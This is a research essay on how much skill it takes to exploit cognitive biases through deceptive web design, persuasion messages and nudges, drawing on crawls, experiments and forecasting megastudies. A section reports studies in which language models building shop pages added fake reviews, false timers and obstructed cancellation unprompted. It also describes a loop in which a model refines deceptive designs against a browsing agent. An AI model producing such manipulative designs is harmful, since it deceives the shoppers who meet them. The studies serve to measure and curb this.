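# How Much Cognitive Sophistication Is Needed to Exploit Human Cognitive Biases in Persuasive Design

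## What it means to exploit a bias, and how to measure the skill it takes

Persuasive design means shaping a product, message or choice so that people become more likely to do or believe something. Much of it draws on cognitive biases, the systematic errors in human judgement that psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Shops, charities, tax offices, political campaigns and app makers all practise it. More recently, computer programs have begun to do it too, some by learning through trial which page sells best and others by holding conversations. The understanding, skill and computing it takes determine whether anyone able to copy a web page can do it, or only a few specialists.

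In the summer of 2020, several Republican campaigns in the United States had a small, already ticked box on their donation pages that repeated each gift every month unless the donor cleared it. During September and October, eight of sixteen large campaigns made the repeat weekly. In *Dark defaults*, Posner, Simonov and colleagues (2023) matched federal donation records to archived copies of the websites and found that the share of donations that started a weekly series rose from 2.8% in the week before the switch to 10.1% in the week after. They note that the switch took only an edit to a website's code.

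The maker of the box had to know little more than that people tend to leave ticked boxes ticked. Posner and colleagues suspect that many donors never saw the box, because the switch to a ticked box raised refund requests for weekly gifts but not for other gifts, and in a pilot laboratory experiment about half the people who met a similar box did not notice that it had made them buy something. Other researchers explain such effects by laziness or by trust in whoever set the option. The box works the same way whichever explanation is right, so its maker did not need to know why it worked or anything about any particular donor. The campaigns did need many visitors. The $43.5 million that Posner and colleagues attribute to the weekly box depended on how many people visited those pages as well as on how the box affected each of them.

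### Bias, persuasion and manipulation

A cognitive bias is a predictable departure of human judgement or choice from a stated standard, such as consistency or the person's own interest. *Rationality and the illusion of choice* contrasts research on decisions with research on memory, where a word either was on the list or was not, so nobody argues about what counts as a mistake. A researcher who studies decisions needs a theory of correct choice, usually from economics or mathematics, before calling anyone wrong. Sometimes consistency is a sufficient standard. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people's choices between treatments for an imaginary disease shifted when the description counted lives saved instead of deaths, though the facts were identical. For the donation box, the standard is what the donor meant to do, which Posner and colleagues could not observe and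 had to infer from refunds.

A deceptive design is an interface that steers users into choices they would not make if well informed and unhurried. The older name is "dark pattern", coined by the designer Harry Brignull. *Deceptive Checkboxes Should Not Open Our Checkbooks* (2021), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, gives his definition as tricks that make people do things they didn't mean to, and uses the pre-ticked donation box as an example. Some academic definitions exclude such tricks from persuasive design. *Persuasive Systems Design* (Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa, 2009) defines persuasive systems as software that changes attitudes or behaviour "without using coercion or deception". A broader definition that includes deception is more useful for a question about skill, since honest and deceptive designs can rely on the same bias.

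Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent or return visits. The measurement is the same whether a person opens an app twenty times a day because it is useful or because they cannot stop.

Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or using their biases instead of giving them relevant reasons. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines this contrast more precisely. Its definitions are for the output of AI systems, but they fit a web page or a salesman equally well. Both rational persuasion and manipulation are likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion does so through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or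 by misrepresenting information, and it must also be likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. This last condition can exclude some uses of a bias, such as a pension scheme that enrols staff automatically and tells them so plainly, which doesn't obviously damage anyone's judgement.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats this distinction as an open problem. Sources also disagree about intent. Smashing Magazine's *Persuasive Design* (2026), a trade article, distinguishes good uses from bad ones by the designer's intent, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues' definition depends on how the influence works and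 does not require intent. Their definition fits better when nobody plans the effect. For example, a company that repeatedly tests its pages and keeps whatever sells may end up with a misleading page that no employee set out to write.

### Three biases

The default effect is the tendency to stay with whatever option is already in place. *Social Care Insurance*, a review of what moves people to buy cover, cites the best-known field case, in which an American employer began enrolling new staff in its retirement plan unless they objected. A year after joining, 86% of automatically enrolled staff were in the plan, compared with 49% of those who had to sign up. *Framing the Default* lists three explanations: keeping the default saves effort, people read it as a recommendation, and people prefer things to stay as they are. It also cites a pooled estimate of *d* = 0.68 from published studies, so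 the average effect was about two-thirds of the usual spread between individuals. That is large for behavioural research, but the true average is probably lower because journals favour studies that find an effect.

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains will refuse a coin flip to win £15 or lose £10, even though such bets make money on average. A cancellation page that lists everything the subscriber is about to lose exploits this tendency. Loss aversion may also help explain why people stick with defaults. *Beyond Standard Defaults* argues that people feel what they give up by leaving the current option more keenly than what they might gain from another.

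Intermittent rewards come on some occasions and not others, unpredictably. Slot machines work this way, and so does a social feed that has something interesting on one visit in five. People and animals who learn a habit under unpredictable rewards tend to keep it up longer after the rewards stop than those rewarded every time. In Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a chapter from his book, Brignull remarks that the "habit-forming" model in Nir Eyal's *Hooked* is nearly identical to the loops that Natasha Dow Schüll described among gamblers and called addiction by design. This comparison is his interpretation, and it doesn't show how strongly an app draws people back. By the standard of consistency, that pull is a bias only when the person would rather have spent the time on something else.

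### The tasks, and how to check the result

Turning a bias into changed behaviour involves five separate tasks.

1. Find a weakness. A designer can notice one, read about it, or look it up: Brignull mentions a company that publishes a library of biases as ideas for tests.
2. Build something that uses it, which means turning a general tendency into a particular box, price or sentence.
3. Check that it works on the people in question.
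4. Adapt it as people learn. Among donors who had already started one weekly series, Posner and colleagues found that the effect of the box faded until, by the fourth week, they could not distinguish it from zero.
5. Fit it to a person, by choosing what to show or say in the light of what that individual wants, fears or has just replied.

The campaigns got by with very little of this. They already had a monthly box to modify, they showed the same form to everybody, and they hardly had to adapt because inexperienced donors kept arriving.

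Checking whether a design changed people's behaviour is hard because behaviour changes for many reasons at once. Political donations, for example, rise as an election approaches whether or not anyone changes the donation form. A randomised experiment deals with this by choosing at random who sees the new design, with everyone else as the control group. Because chance alone decides who is in each group, a difference in their behaviour that is too large to be due to chance must come from the design. An A/B test is a randomised experiment on the users of a live product.

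Brignull's chapter describes such a test, which the British government ran in 2013 on more than a million people who had just renewed their vehicle tax online. Visitors saw one of eight versions of a page inviting them to join the organ donor register. On the control page, 2.3% went on to register. Another version added a short appeal that asked visitors whether they would accept a transplant and, if so, to help others, and 3.2% registered. The difference is 0.9 percentage points (pp). The same difference can be reported as a relative increase of about 39%, which sounds much larger. The pension default, by comparison, had an effect of 37 pp.

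Posner and colleagues had no such experiment, because the campaigns chose when to switch. They compared the eight that switched with the eight that did not, assuming that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They concede that a campaign might have switched because less money was coming in, but argue that the exact date was still close to arbitrary. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, though a threefold jump within two weeks is hard to explain by anything other than the switch.

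The meaning of a result also depends on the control group. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider questions of policy, finance or health. Some talked to a language model that argued for one side, while the control group flipped over information cards that also favored one side. The difference between the groups therefore measures what the conversation added to the effect of slanted information, which is smaller than the total effect of persuasion.

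### Four yardsticks for sophistication

Sophistication is the understanding, skill and modelling of other minds that a designer or program brings to the work. It has four measures, and a high score on one does not imply a high score on the others. Knowledge of psychology is the ability to name and explain a bias. Predictive ability is the ability to say beforehand which design will perform best, and by roughly how much. Modelling of the individual is forming a picture of one person good enough to guide the next move. Computing or model size is the amount of calculation a program performs or, for a language model, the number of adjustable values it has.

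A tax experiment shows how much the first two can differ. Researchers working with Britain's tax authority tested five reminder letters on 100,000 taxpayers. Three of the letters used social proof, the tendency to do what others do. In Brignull's table, the plain statement that nine out of ten people pay on time got a 1.3% response, below the 1.6% for the two letters about public services. Adding "in the UK" and a line telling readers they were in the small minority who had not paid raised the response to 5.1%. Someone who knew all about social proof could easily have sent the worst letter of the five. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap between technique and result. How often their model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds or their behaviour.

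Modelling the individual matters most when influence takes time. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa describe a pedometer user who first cares about steps and later about calories, so a prompt that suited the user in the first month no longer does in the third. El-Sayed and colleagues see live exchange as a new kind of risk because a program can adjust its approach to each reply and, over a long exchange, influence a person in steps too small to notice. The donation box scores zero on modelling the individual and close to zero on computing. A program can also use heavy computing and no psychology, if it only tallies clicks and shows the leading version more often.

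Data, reach and speed should be counted separately from skill. Data are records of what people did, reach is the number of people a designer can show a version to, and speed is how quickly one trial can follow another. All three raise the odds of finding something that works, but none of them involves understanding people. If the organ donor page's traffic was split evenly, each version had about 125,000 visitors, and the 0.9 pp difference came to some 1,100 extra registrations, far more than chance would explain. A small charity with 500 visitors per version could have written the same sentence and would have expected about 12 registrations on one page and 16 on the other, a gap that chance often produces. Its author would have learned nothing from the test, despite being just as skilled. Counting the government's traffic as sophistication therefore overstates how much insight good persuasion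 takes.

### Two rival expectations

One might expect crude methods to be enough. Biases are useful to designers because they are regular, and finding a regular weakness again doesn't take exceptional skill. Brignull calls the default effect "easy to employ" and very powerful, and adds that once a test shows a design to be more profitable, a business will probably adopt it with little further discussion. B. J. Fogg has made a similar point. He ran Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab and, according to MIT Technology Review (2010), taught many people who went on to work at Facebook and Google. *The Facebook Class* (Gianchandani, 2011) quotes him on a course in which students released apps to the public and watched what happened. Fogg said that engineers over-think, and that complicated apps "never worked — and simple things took off". He was recalling his own course, and he didn't mention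 how many simple apps failed.

The opposite expectation is that behaviour is hard to change and that reliable manipulation takes rare skill. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa argue that getting someone to act once is fairly easy, producing lasting change is much harder, and changing an attitude so that it directs behaviour may be hardest. They write that effective persuasion may be impossible without careful study of the user, the moment and the message. They did not test this theory, but measured results give it some support. Posner and colleagues describe an ongoing controversy over whether rearranging choices has large effects, and the effect sizes vary widely between settings. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulation by the same model differed between subjects and between countries. Even well-known defaults can have less effect than expected. European countries that presume consent to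 organ donation record consent rates above 85%, but the economist Richard Thaler found that hospital staff usually ask the family anyway, so the presumed consent often has no effect.

Much of the disagreement may arise because people have different tasks in mind. Those who think exploiting a bias is easy are mostly thinking of getting one click from a hurried stranger on a page with heavy traffic. Those who think it is hard are thinking of creating lasting beliefs and habits. Researchers can still test the two views against each other. If crude methods suffice, a novice using a copied design should get most of the effect an expert gets, and so should a program with no model of people. If the skill is rare, results should improve with expertise, and copied designs should often fail on other sites.

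## Copying known deceptive designs

Copying is the easiest way to exploit a bias, because someone else has already found the weakness and built a design that uses it. The copier may never check whether the copy works. Online shops are a good place to observe copying because they can all see each other's pages. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) searched about 11,000 shopping sites for deceptive designs and found false countdowns, hidden costs, forced registration, obstructed cancellation and refusal buttons worded to make people feel guilty.

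### Five designs, step by step

When a shopper opens a product page with a false countdown, a script starts a clock next to the discount, set to an hour, for example. When the clock reaches zero, it either restarts or stops without ending the discount. The countdown exploits scarcity bias, the tendency to value something more because there is little of it, by making the time left to buy seem scarce. Building one requires knowing how to put a timer on a web page. A false timer is probably easier to build than an honest one, which has to be connected to the end time of a real sale.

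A hidden cost depends on the order of the pages. The shop shows a low price, lets the customer choose a product and enter an address and card number, and adds a fee just before the order goes through. At the flower seller ProFlowers, the fee was $2.99 for "Care & Handling". Mathur and colleagues attribute the effect to the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of the effort already spent on it. That may be part of it, but some customers will pay because they value the time needed to start again at another shop at more than $2.99, which isn't an error.

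Forced registration requires visitors to create an account to get what they came for. For example, they follow a link to a product, and a window covers the page until they sign up. Some shops also bundle the terms of use with a subscription to marketing emails, so visitors can't agree to one without the other.

Obstructed cancellation makes a service harder to leave than to join. Sportsman's Guide, an American retailer, let customers join its discount club online, under the impression that they could cancel at any time, and the fee renewed every year. It disclosed only in its terms of service that members had to phone customer service to cancel.

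Mathur and colleagues list no cognitive bias for forced registration or obstructed cancellation. To use either, a designer needs control over how people proceed or cancel, but hardly any knowledge of psychology. People register because they can't continue otherwise, and they keep paying because cancelling is a nuisance. Procrastination presumably helps the seller of a subscription, but obstructed cancellation would also work on a perfectly consistent person who would rather pay the fee than spend time on the phone cancelling.

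The guilt-laden refusal usually appears in a pop-up window that offers a discount in return for an email address. The accept button has an ordinary label, but the refuse button reads something like "No thanks, I hate saving money", so anyone who declines the newsletter has to agree to a silly statement about themselves. The design combines shame with the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, and anyone who has seen one such button can write another.

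### Designs for sale

To find these designs, Mathur and colleagues wrote a program that simulated a customer. It opened 53,180 product pages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites, chose a size or colour where required, put the product in the cart and continued towards the checkout without paying. It also split the pages into about 13 million short pieces of text. The researchers removed duplicates and used software to group similar pieces, which left 10,277 groups for a person to look through. They then checked the suspicious ones against screenshots and the live sites.

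"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 deceptive designs on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites checked. The true share must be higher, since the method looked only for text on product, cart and checkout pages, and in a trial on 100 product pages the program reached the checkout from only 66. Messages about low stock were the most common design (632), followed by countdown timers (393), notices about what other customers were doing (313) and refusal options worded to cause guilt (169). Obstructed cancellation turned up on only 31 sites, forced registration on six and hidden costs on five. These low counts are less reliable, because the program bought nothing and so had nothing to cancel, and it often stopped before the page where a hidden fee would appear.

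A timer may be honest, so the program checked the sites every four hours for five days. Of the 393 timers, 157 either restarted after reaching zero or ran out with no effect on the offer. Another 20 sites showed false notices about other customers, and most of these sites generated the notices at random, for instance by using a random number for how many people were looking at a product. Seventeen shops invented their stock levels, and sixteen of them lowered the figure in a fixed pattern. Eight of the seventeen used code written by others, such as Hurrify and Booster, two popular add-ons for Shopify shops.

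Mathur and colleagues traced the notices about other customers back to their suppliers. If a pop-up claimed that Jane from Washington had just bought a lamp, they looked for "Jane" and "Washington" in the data the browser had received and noted which company's server had sent them. They found 22 outside firms and add-ons, with code on 1,066 of the shopping sites. Some of those shops may not have shown a deceptive design, because many of the firms also sold other marketing services. But Fresh Relevance openly invited shops to play on customers' fear of missing out. Boost had a page called "Fake it till you make it" about creating fake orders, and the Woocommerce Notification add-on also promised to invent orders. The most widespread supplier, Beeketing, had code on 406 of the shops. Its Sales Pop add-on let owners type in sales that had never happened, until Shopify temporarily removed it.

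A shop owner who uses such an add-on needs to know only that it exists and how to install it. The supplier does the rest, which can be as simple as compiling a list of first names and towns. Some suppliers may have refined their products by experiment, but the crawl provides no evidence that a false notice requires this.

Deceptive designs were also more common on more popular sites. Large shops may employ people who are skilled at deceptive design, or they may buy more add-ons; we can't tell which from the crawl. Either way, designers looking for ideas are most likely to visit the sites that have the most deceptive designs to copy.

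### Whether the copies work

The crawl counted designs but did not measure whether they changed people's behavior. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested this with random assignment in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. Nearly 2,000 American adults filled in a survey about privacy and were then told that, because of their answers, they would get a data protection plan, free at first and then for a monthly fee. In the group that could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted.

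A second group saw a mild version. The button "Accept and continue (recommended)" was preselected, and the button next to it said "Other options" instead of offering a refusal. Anyone who kept trying to refuse had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. In this group, 25.8% accepted. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft, each of which people had to stay on for ten seconds, and then a question worded so that it was hard to tell which button meant no. Acceptance rose to 41.9%.

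The mild version raised acceptance by 14.5 percentage points and the aggressive one by 30.6. These are large effects for stock designs put together by two legal scholars, one of whom has a doctorate in psychology. People were about as likely to accept at $8.99 a month as at $2.99. Participants with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild version. Only the aggressive version made people angry, which gives a firm that hopes to keep its customers a reason to stop at the mild one. The percentages may not carry over to a real shop, because people answering a survey want to finish it and these participants did not have a bank card in hand.

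Knowing what is going on may not protect people much either. Strahilevitz and three other co-authors later wrote *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Dark Patterns?*, partly to learn whether distraction makes people easier to steer, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. They put several common designs into the privacy settings of a mock video-streaming site. The designs led people to give up private information even when they had been told to protect as much of it as possible.

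In their second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse worked best. Loaded language, such as a refusal option worded to make people feel guilty, and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well. Telling people to act now did not make them more likely to buy.

That last result is surprising given how common such messages were in the crawl. Messages about time running out, low stock or high demand made up 1,160 of the 1,818 designs that Mathur and colleagues found, or nearly two-thirds. They may work better in shops than in the experiment, because shoes in a shopper's size can sell out, unlike a data protection plan. But many shops may also have copied a design that does little for them and never found out. Copying a design requires almost no understanding, so its popularity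 is weak evidence that it works. In the Luguri and Strahilevitz experiment, a copier would have done well with a trick question but gained nothing from the most common design on the web.

### Expertise in a book

Published manuals can help with that choice. The best known is *Influence* (1984) by Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who spent about three years training undercover with salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers. He reduced what he saw to six principles: reciprocity, consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity. Social proof and scarcity are also the names of two of the seven categories into which Mathur and colleagues sort their deceptive designs. Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014) describes a four-step loop for apps. A trigger such as a notification prompts the user to act, the action brings a reward that varies, and the user then puts something into the product (a photo, a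 contact, a preference) that makes the next visit more likely.

These books are fairly good at teaching readers to recognise biases, but much less useful for predicting how well a design will work. After an evening with Cialdini's book, a reader can name a bias and recognise it on a rival's website the next day. Yet scarcity is one of his six principles, and the urgent messages in the Luguri and Strahilevitz experiment had no effect. Social proof was just as unreliable in the British tax letters. The principles indicate which direction to push in, but not how strongly a given sentence on a given page will affect people.

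The manuals also differ in how much work they leave to the reader. A countdown timer is complete once copied, but Eyal's loop is only an outline, and someone who copies it still needs a product that is occasionally worth coming back for. No add-on supplies that, which may be why shops can buy ready-made tools for creating false urgency while most apps built to form habits presumably fail to form any.

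### Language models as copiers

Language models learn from text that includes many shops' pages and much advice about selling. They can also write the code for a web page, so people no longer need to know how to code to build one. In *vibe coding*, a person describes the software they want and a model writes the code. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) points out that people who can't read code depend heavily on what the model gives them, including any faults it has picked up from its training data.

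In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 participants to build a web page for an imaginary sneaker company using the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o. The page was either a product overview or a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Participants then had to improve it twice so that more people would buy the company's own shoe or sign up. They had to write the requests in their own words and could not edit the code. None of them needed to ask for a deceptive design, and a typical request was "we need to get more people to buy our product".

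All 20 websites contained at least one deceptive design, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The designs included timers, limited offers and reviews from customers who did not exist. ChatGPT's output included only one warning in the study. According to Fast Company, the warning was that a pre-ticked newsletter box needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions", which is a concern for the shop more than for its customers. Most participants were happy with the result, and only four mentioned possible problems when asked about the social implications. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave broadly similar results in a small follow-up.

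The requests that Krauß and colleagues call neutral did not favour any method, but they did give the model a sales target. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, compared requests with and without business goals. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 write parts of an online shop, such as a search box, a cart or a form for cancelling a membership. Each model wrote 15 kinds of component six times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,080 components across the four models. One set of instructions mentioned nobody's interests, another added nine business goals, such as maximising sales and time on site, and the third added seven usability rules. Every request also told the model to make the component closely resemble a real e-commerce website and to explain its design choices.

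Four people with backgrounds in interaction design then looked for deceptive designs by hand, and the researchers counted only those that at least two of them had marked. At least one deceptive design appeared in 55.8% of the components. The share was 52.5% with no stated interest and 68.3% with the business goals, although none of the nine goals mentioned deception. With the usability rules it was 46.7%, but the difference from 52.5% could be due to chance. All 72 banners for current deals contained a deceptive design, as did 82% of the cancellation forms, but only 6% of the search boxes did.

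The 55.8% figure depends on a broad definition. The largest group of findings, 226 of 1,061, concerned colour, such as a red button that would create urgency, according to the model's output. Another 114 concerned missing information, often a sign-up form with no privacy notice. Many honest shops use red buttons, and a component written on its own may lack a privacy notice through simple omission. A false review is a much clearer case of deception than either.

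Chen and colleagues also compared the models' output with the human-made shops in the crawl. Designs that steer people through the look or layout of the page made up 63.2% of the models' total and 5.6% of the human total. Designs that apply pressure, such as urgency, shame and claims about other customers, made up 14.0% of the models' total and 91.0% of the human total. Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely on visual presentation more than human designers do. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Mathur and colleagues left colour and style out of their search and found visual tricks only by chance while examining the text, so the crawl could have missed many others. The percentages also describe only the mix of deceptive designs, so they don't show whether models use such designs more often than people do.

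Neither study covers models released in 2026. Results for these newer models could differ in either direction, since they write better code but may also have had more training against deceiving people.

### Skill or imitation

A language model that adds a timer to a shoe shop's site may be choosing it because timers increase sales, or may just be copying other shoe shops. Krauß and colleagues favour the second explanation. They build on Brignull's idea that deceptive designs spread when people copy successful sites, and suggest that language models do the same on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues told the models in their experiment to make designs that resembled real shops, so imitation was part of the task.

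Some of the results do look more purposeful. The models used more deceptive designs when they had business goals, and they matched the designs to the context, for example by listing lost benefits on cancellation forms, where this might keep a customer. The models could also explain the purpose of their choices. A model can also make deceptive designs less manipulative. In *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) asked one to revise deceptive elements in this way, and 91% were less manipulative after three rounds. Chen and colleagues cite a weaker result, in which GPT-4o removed the suspect code in 45% of cases and sometimes added new tricks.

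This is good evidence that models have the kind of knowledge found in the manuals, but poor evidence of skill, because imitation could produce all of it. Cancellation pages on the web list the benefits a customer would lose, and articles about raising sales recommend urgency and explain why in the same paragraph. A model that had learned from both would write the design and the reason for it without being able to predict how many people would respond.

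Chen and colleagues suggest that models built for step-by-step reasoning may be better at deception, because the two such models among the four they tested, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the most deceptive components. Four models are too few to show this, especially as they differ in many other ways. The gap was also modest, with 60.7% of Gemini's components deceptive against 55.9% of GPT-4.1's. Some deceptive design choices, such as colouring a button red, also don't require a long chain of reasoning.

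Krauß and colleagues and Chen and colleagues showed that the designs were present, but neither tested the pages on customers, which better evidence would require. A researcher could ask a model for the page that will get the most sign-ups, then randomly show visitors either that page or one assembled from the most common designs on the web. If the model only imitates, its page should do no better. The researcher could also have the model rank several pages by expected sign-ups before testing them. The tests would have to be unpublished, because a model that ranked trick questions above urgent messages might only be repeating Luguri and Strahilevitz's findings. It would also help to use an unusual setting, such as a shop whose customers are known to distrust timers, because a model that only imitates would probably include a timer anyway.

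Feedback offers another way to tell whether a model is only copying. *DECEPTICON* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model writes a deceptive design into a web page and a web-browsing agent tries to complete a task there. The model then receives a record of the attempt and writes another design. People later discard any designs that fail their checks. If the agent fell for later versions more often than for the first, by more than chance would explain, the model would be adapting to its target, which copying alone can't do. But the loop tests designs on software, so success there may not carry over to people. An agent that reads every word on a page may fall for a false instruction in the small print that a hurried shopper would miss, and it has no reason to feel the guilt that some designs use to get people to accept a newsletter.

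## How well experts predict what will influence people

Anyone can copy a countdown timer, but a designer who understands why people respond to one should be able to predict where it will work. If exploiting biases depends on insight, experts should forecast the results of experiments well, and better than people without their training. Forecasters can misjudge the size of the effects, by expecting too much of every design, or the ranking, by expecting the most from the wrong one. A shop can choose among ten versions of a page using the ranking alone, but it needs to know the size of the effect to decide whether the best version would repay the cost of building it.

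### Fifty-four programmes for getting people to the gym

*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which experts tried to get 61,293 members of an American fitness chain to visit the gym more often. Thirty scientists from 15 universities, working in small independent teams, designed 54 four-week digital programmes. The researchers call this format a megastudy, meaning a field experiment that compares many treatments in the same population, over the same period and by the same measure. Robert Cialdini, who wrote *Influence*, was a co-author.

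According to Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity*, a local news report, the programmes all included planning when to work out, text reminders and small rewards in Amazon points, and the teams added their own ideas. One team paid a bonus for returning after a missed workout. Another used social proof, through trivia questions about how many Americans exercise at least three times a week. Some members were told that the figure was 73% and rising, while others were given a much lower one. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, remarks that nobody seems to have had qualms about the deception.

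During the four weeks, 45% of the programmes raised gym visits by a statistically significant 9% to 27%. By Collins's figures, that is 0.14 to 0.40 extra visits a week, on top of about 1.5. The bonus for returning after a missed workout had the largest effect. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks, even though the members had signed up for help building a habit.

Milkman and colleagues also asked behavioural practitioners, public health academics and lay people to forecast how well the programmes would work. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022) quotes the paper as reporting that there were "no robust correlations" between forecasts and results, and that the forecasts were "9.1 times too optimistic".

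### A forecast of zero

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared forecasts by 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies with a rule that requires no knowledge, which is to predict that no programme will have any effect. The practitioners' mean squared error was 6.02, and the rule's was 0.03. This measure averages the squared gaps between forecasts and results, so large misses count heavily. The practitioners had expected the average programme to add 2.5 visits a week, which would have nearly tripled attendance, but it added about one visit every six weeks.

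Most of this error came from overestimating the programmes' effects. The forecasts were 2.32 visits too high on average, and the square of that accounts for 5.4 of the 6.02. A practitioner could have removed most of the error by dividing every forecast by ten, without learning anything about psychology. Bowen's rule cannot help anyone choose a programme, because it ranks them all equal. His comparison is strong evidence that the practitioners did not know how weak such programmes are, but much weaker evidence about whether they could tell a better programme from a worse one.

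Bowen found the same optimism in forecasts of 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, teams that make small changes to letters, forms and messages to influence what people do. The 237 behavioural scientists expected an average gain of 4.98 percentage points, and the actual gain was 1.61. Those who had run more than five such trials still overestimated the gain by 2.20 points. Bowen suggests that forecasters concentrate on the treatment and forget the weather, work schedules and other influences on behaviour. They have also read journals that favour successful experiments. He cites an estimate by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who assembled the trials, that the academic literature overstates the effects of nudges sixfold.

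Collins notes, however, that in DellaVigna and Linos's own analysis of these trials, the academics overestimated the effects but the practitioners did not. People who regularly see the results of their own trials may learn what size of effect to expect, even if they can't predict which letter will work best.

### Whether the test was fair

Collins, who has designed such interventions himself, suspects that practitioners are poor at ranking programmes, but he argues that the gym megastudy was too small to establish this. Its 61,293 participants were divided among 54 groups, or little more than a thousand each. Groups of that size give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.32 visits a week, and the best programme added only 0.40. Even that programme was statistically distinguishable from fewer than half of the others. Forecasters can hardly be blamed for missing a ranking that the experiment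 did not establish. The common core probably narrowed the differences between programmes further.

Each programme also received few forecasts, about 17 from lay people, nine from academics and five from practitioners, because each forecaster estimated the effects of only three programmes. Few forecasters saw similar programmes side by side, and some of the average forecasts make little sense. For example, one programme paid 725 points, worth $0.52, for each planned visit, and another paid 300 points, worth $1.08. The average forecast was higher for the first, perhaps because forecasters looked at the number of points and not the money.

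A later megastudy by many of the same researchers avoided most of these problems. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes how it compared 22 text messages encouraging 689,693 Walmart pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccine. This time the forecasters considered all 22 messages. Collins reports that forecasts by scientists who had designed the messages did not correlate with the results, while lay people's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6 with them.

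A correlation of 1 means that forecasts and results rise together in a straight line, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no such relation. If both follow a bell curve, a forecaster with a correlation of 0.6 will put two randomly chosen messages in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. On average, the forecaster's top choice will improve on a randomly chosen message by 60% as much as the true best message would. It will therefore usually be a good message, but often not the best of 22. Neither the scientists nor the lay people predicted the winner, which told patients that a flu shot was waiting for them.

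A correlation also doesn't measure whether forecasts are the right size, since forecasts ten times too high can still correlate perfectly with the results. For the flu messages, reports conflict on whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Collins reports that the scientists underestimated the average gain by about a quarter. Bowen found that 24 professors and graduate students expected 4.5 extra vaccinations per hundred people, when the actual number was 2.1. A few very high forecasts could explain the difference if Bowen used a mean and Collins a median, because they raise a mean far more than a median, but it's not clear that the two used different averages.

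### Political professionals

Campaigns pay for skill in persuasion, so politics is a promising place to look for it. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study by David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and two colleagues. They collected 172 written messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt, and measured how much each one changed opinions in a survey experiment with 23,167 people. When they asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict which messages would be most effective, the practitioners did no better than the public.

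Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade people. The practitioners had no meaningful advantage, although 91% of them were directly involved in developing messages, and neither experience nor expertise on an issue helped. They were better at estimating how large the effects would be, because the public overestimated how persuadable other people were.

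The messages came from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, so professionals had already selected them. Practitioners may be good at discarding hopeless messages but poor at ranking the rest. To test this, the researchers would have needed to include some messages that no campaign would send. The experiment is better evidence against practitioners' ability to pick the best message from a professional shortlist than against their ability to discard bad ones. A campaign pays for the ability to pick the best when it asks a consultant to choose between two finished drafts.

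General theories of persuasion have been little better than practitioners' judgement at predicting what will influence people. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 video advertisements that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested with a company called Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The 146 experiments involved more than 500,000 people, who watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service film, chosen at random, and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, including those with disappointing results, so publication bias could not inflate the findings.

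The average advertisement shifted voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, and in 2020 by 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in other races. The standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average, so it was common for an advertisement to be 50% more effective than average. A campaign that could identify such advertisements in advance would gain a lot.

Research assistants rated the advertisements on features that academics and consultants think important, including negative tone, anger, new facts and ordinary people as speakers. Of 39 tests of whether a feature predicted success consistently across elections, only one found that it did. In both 2020 contests, pushier advertisements improved opinions of the candidate more, though not voting intentions. This result is shaky because the raters hardly agreed on which advertisements were pushy (their agreement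 was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

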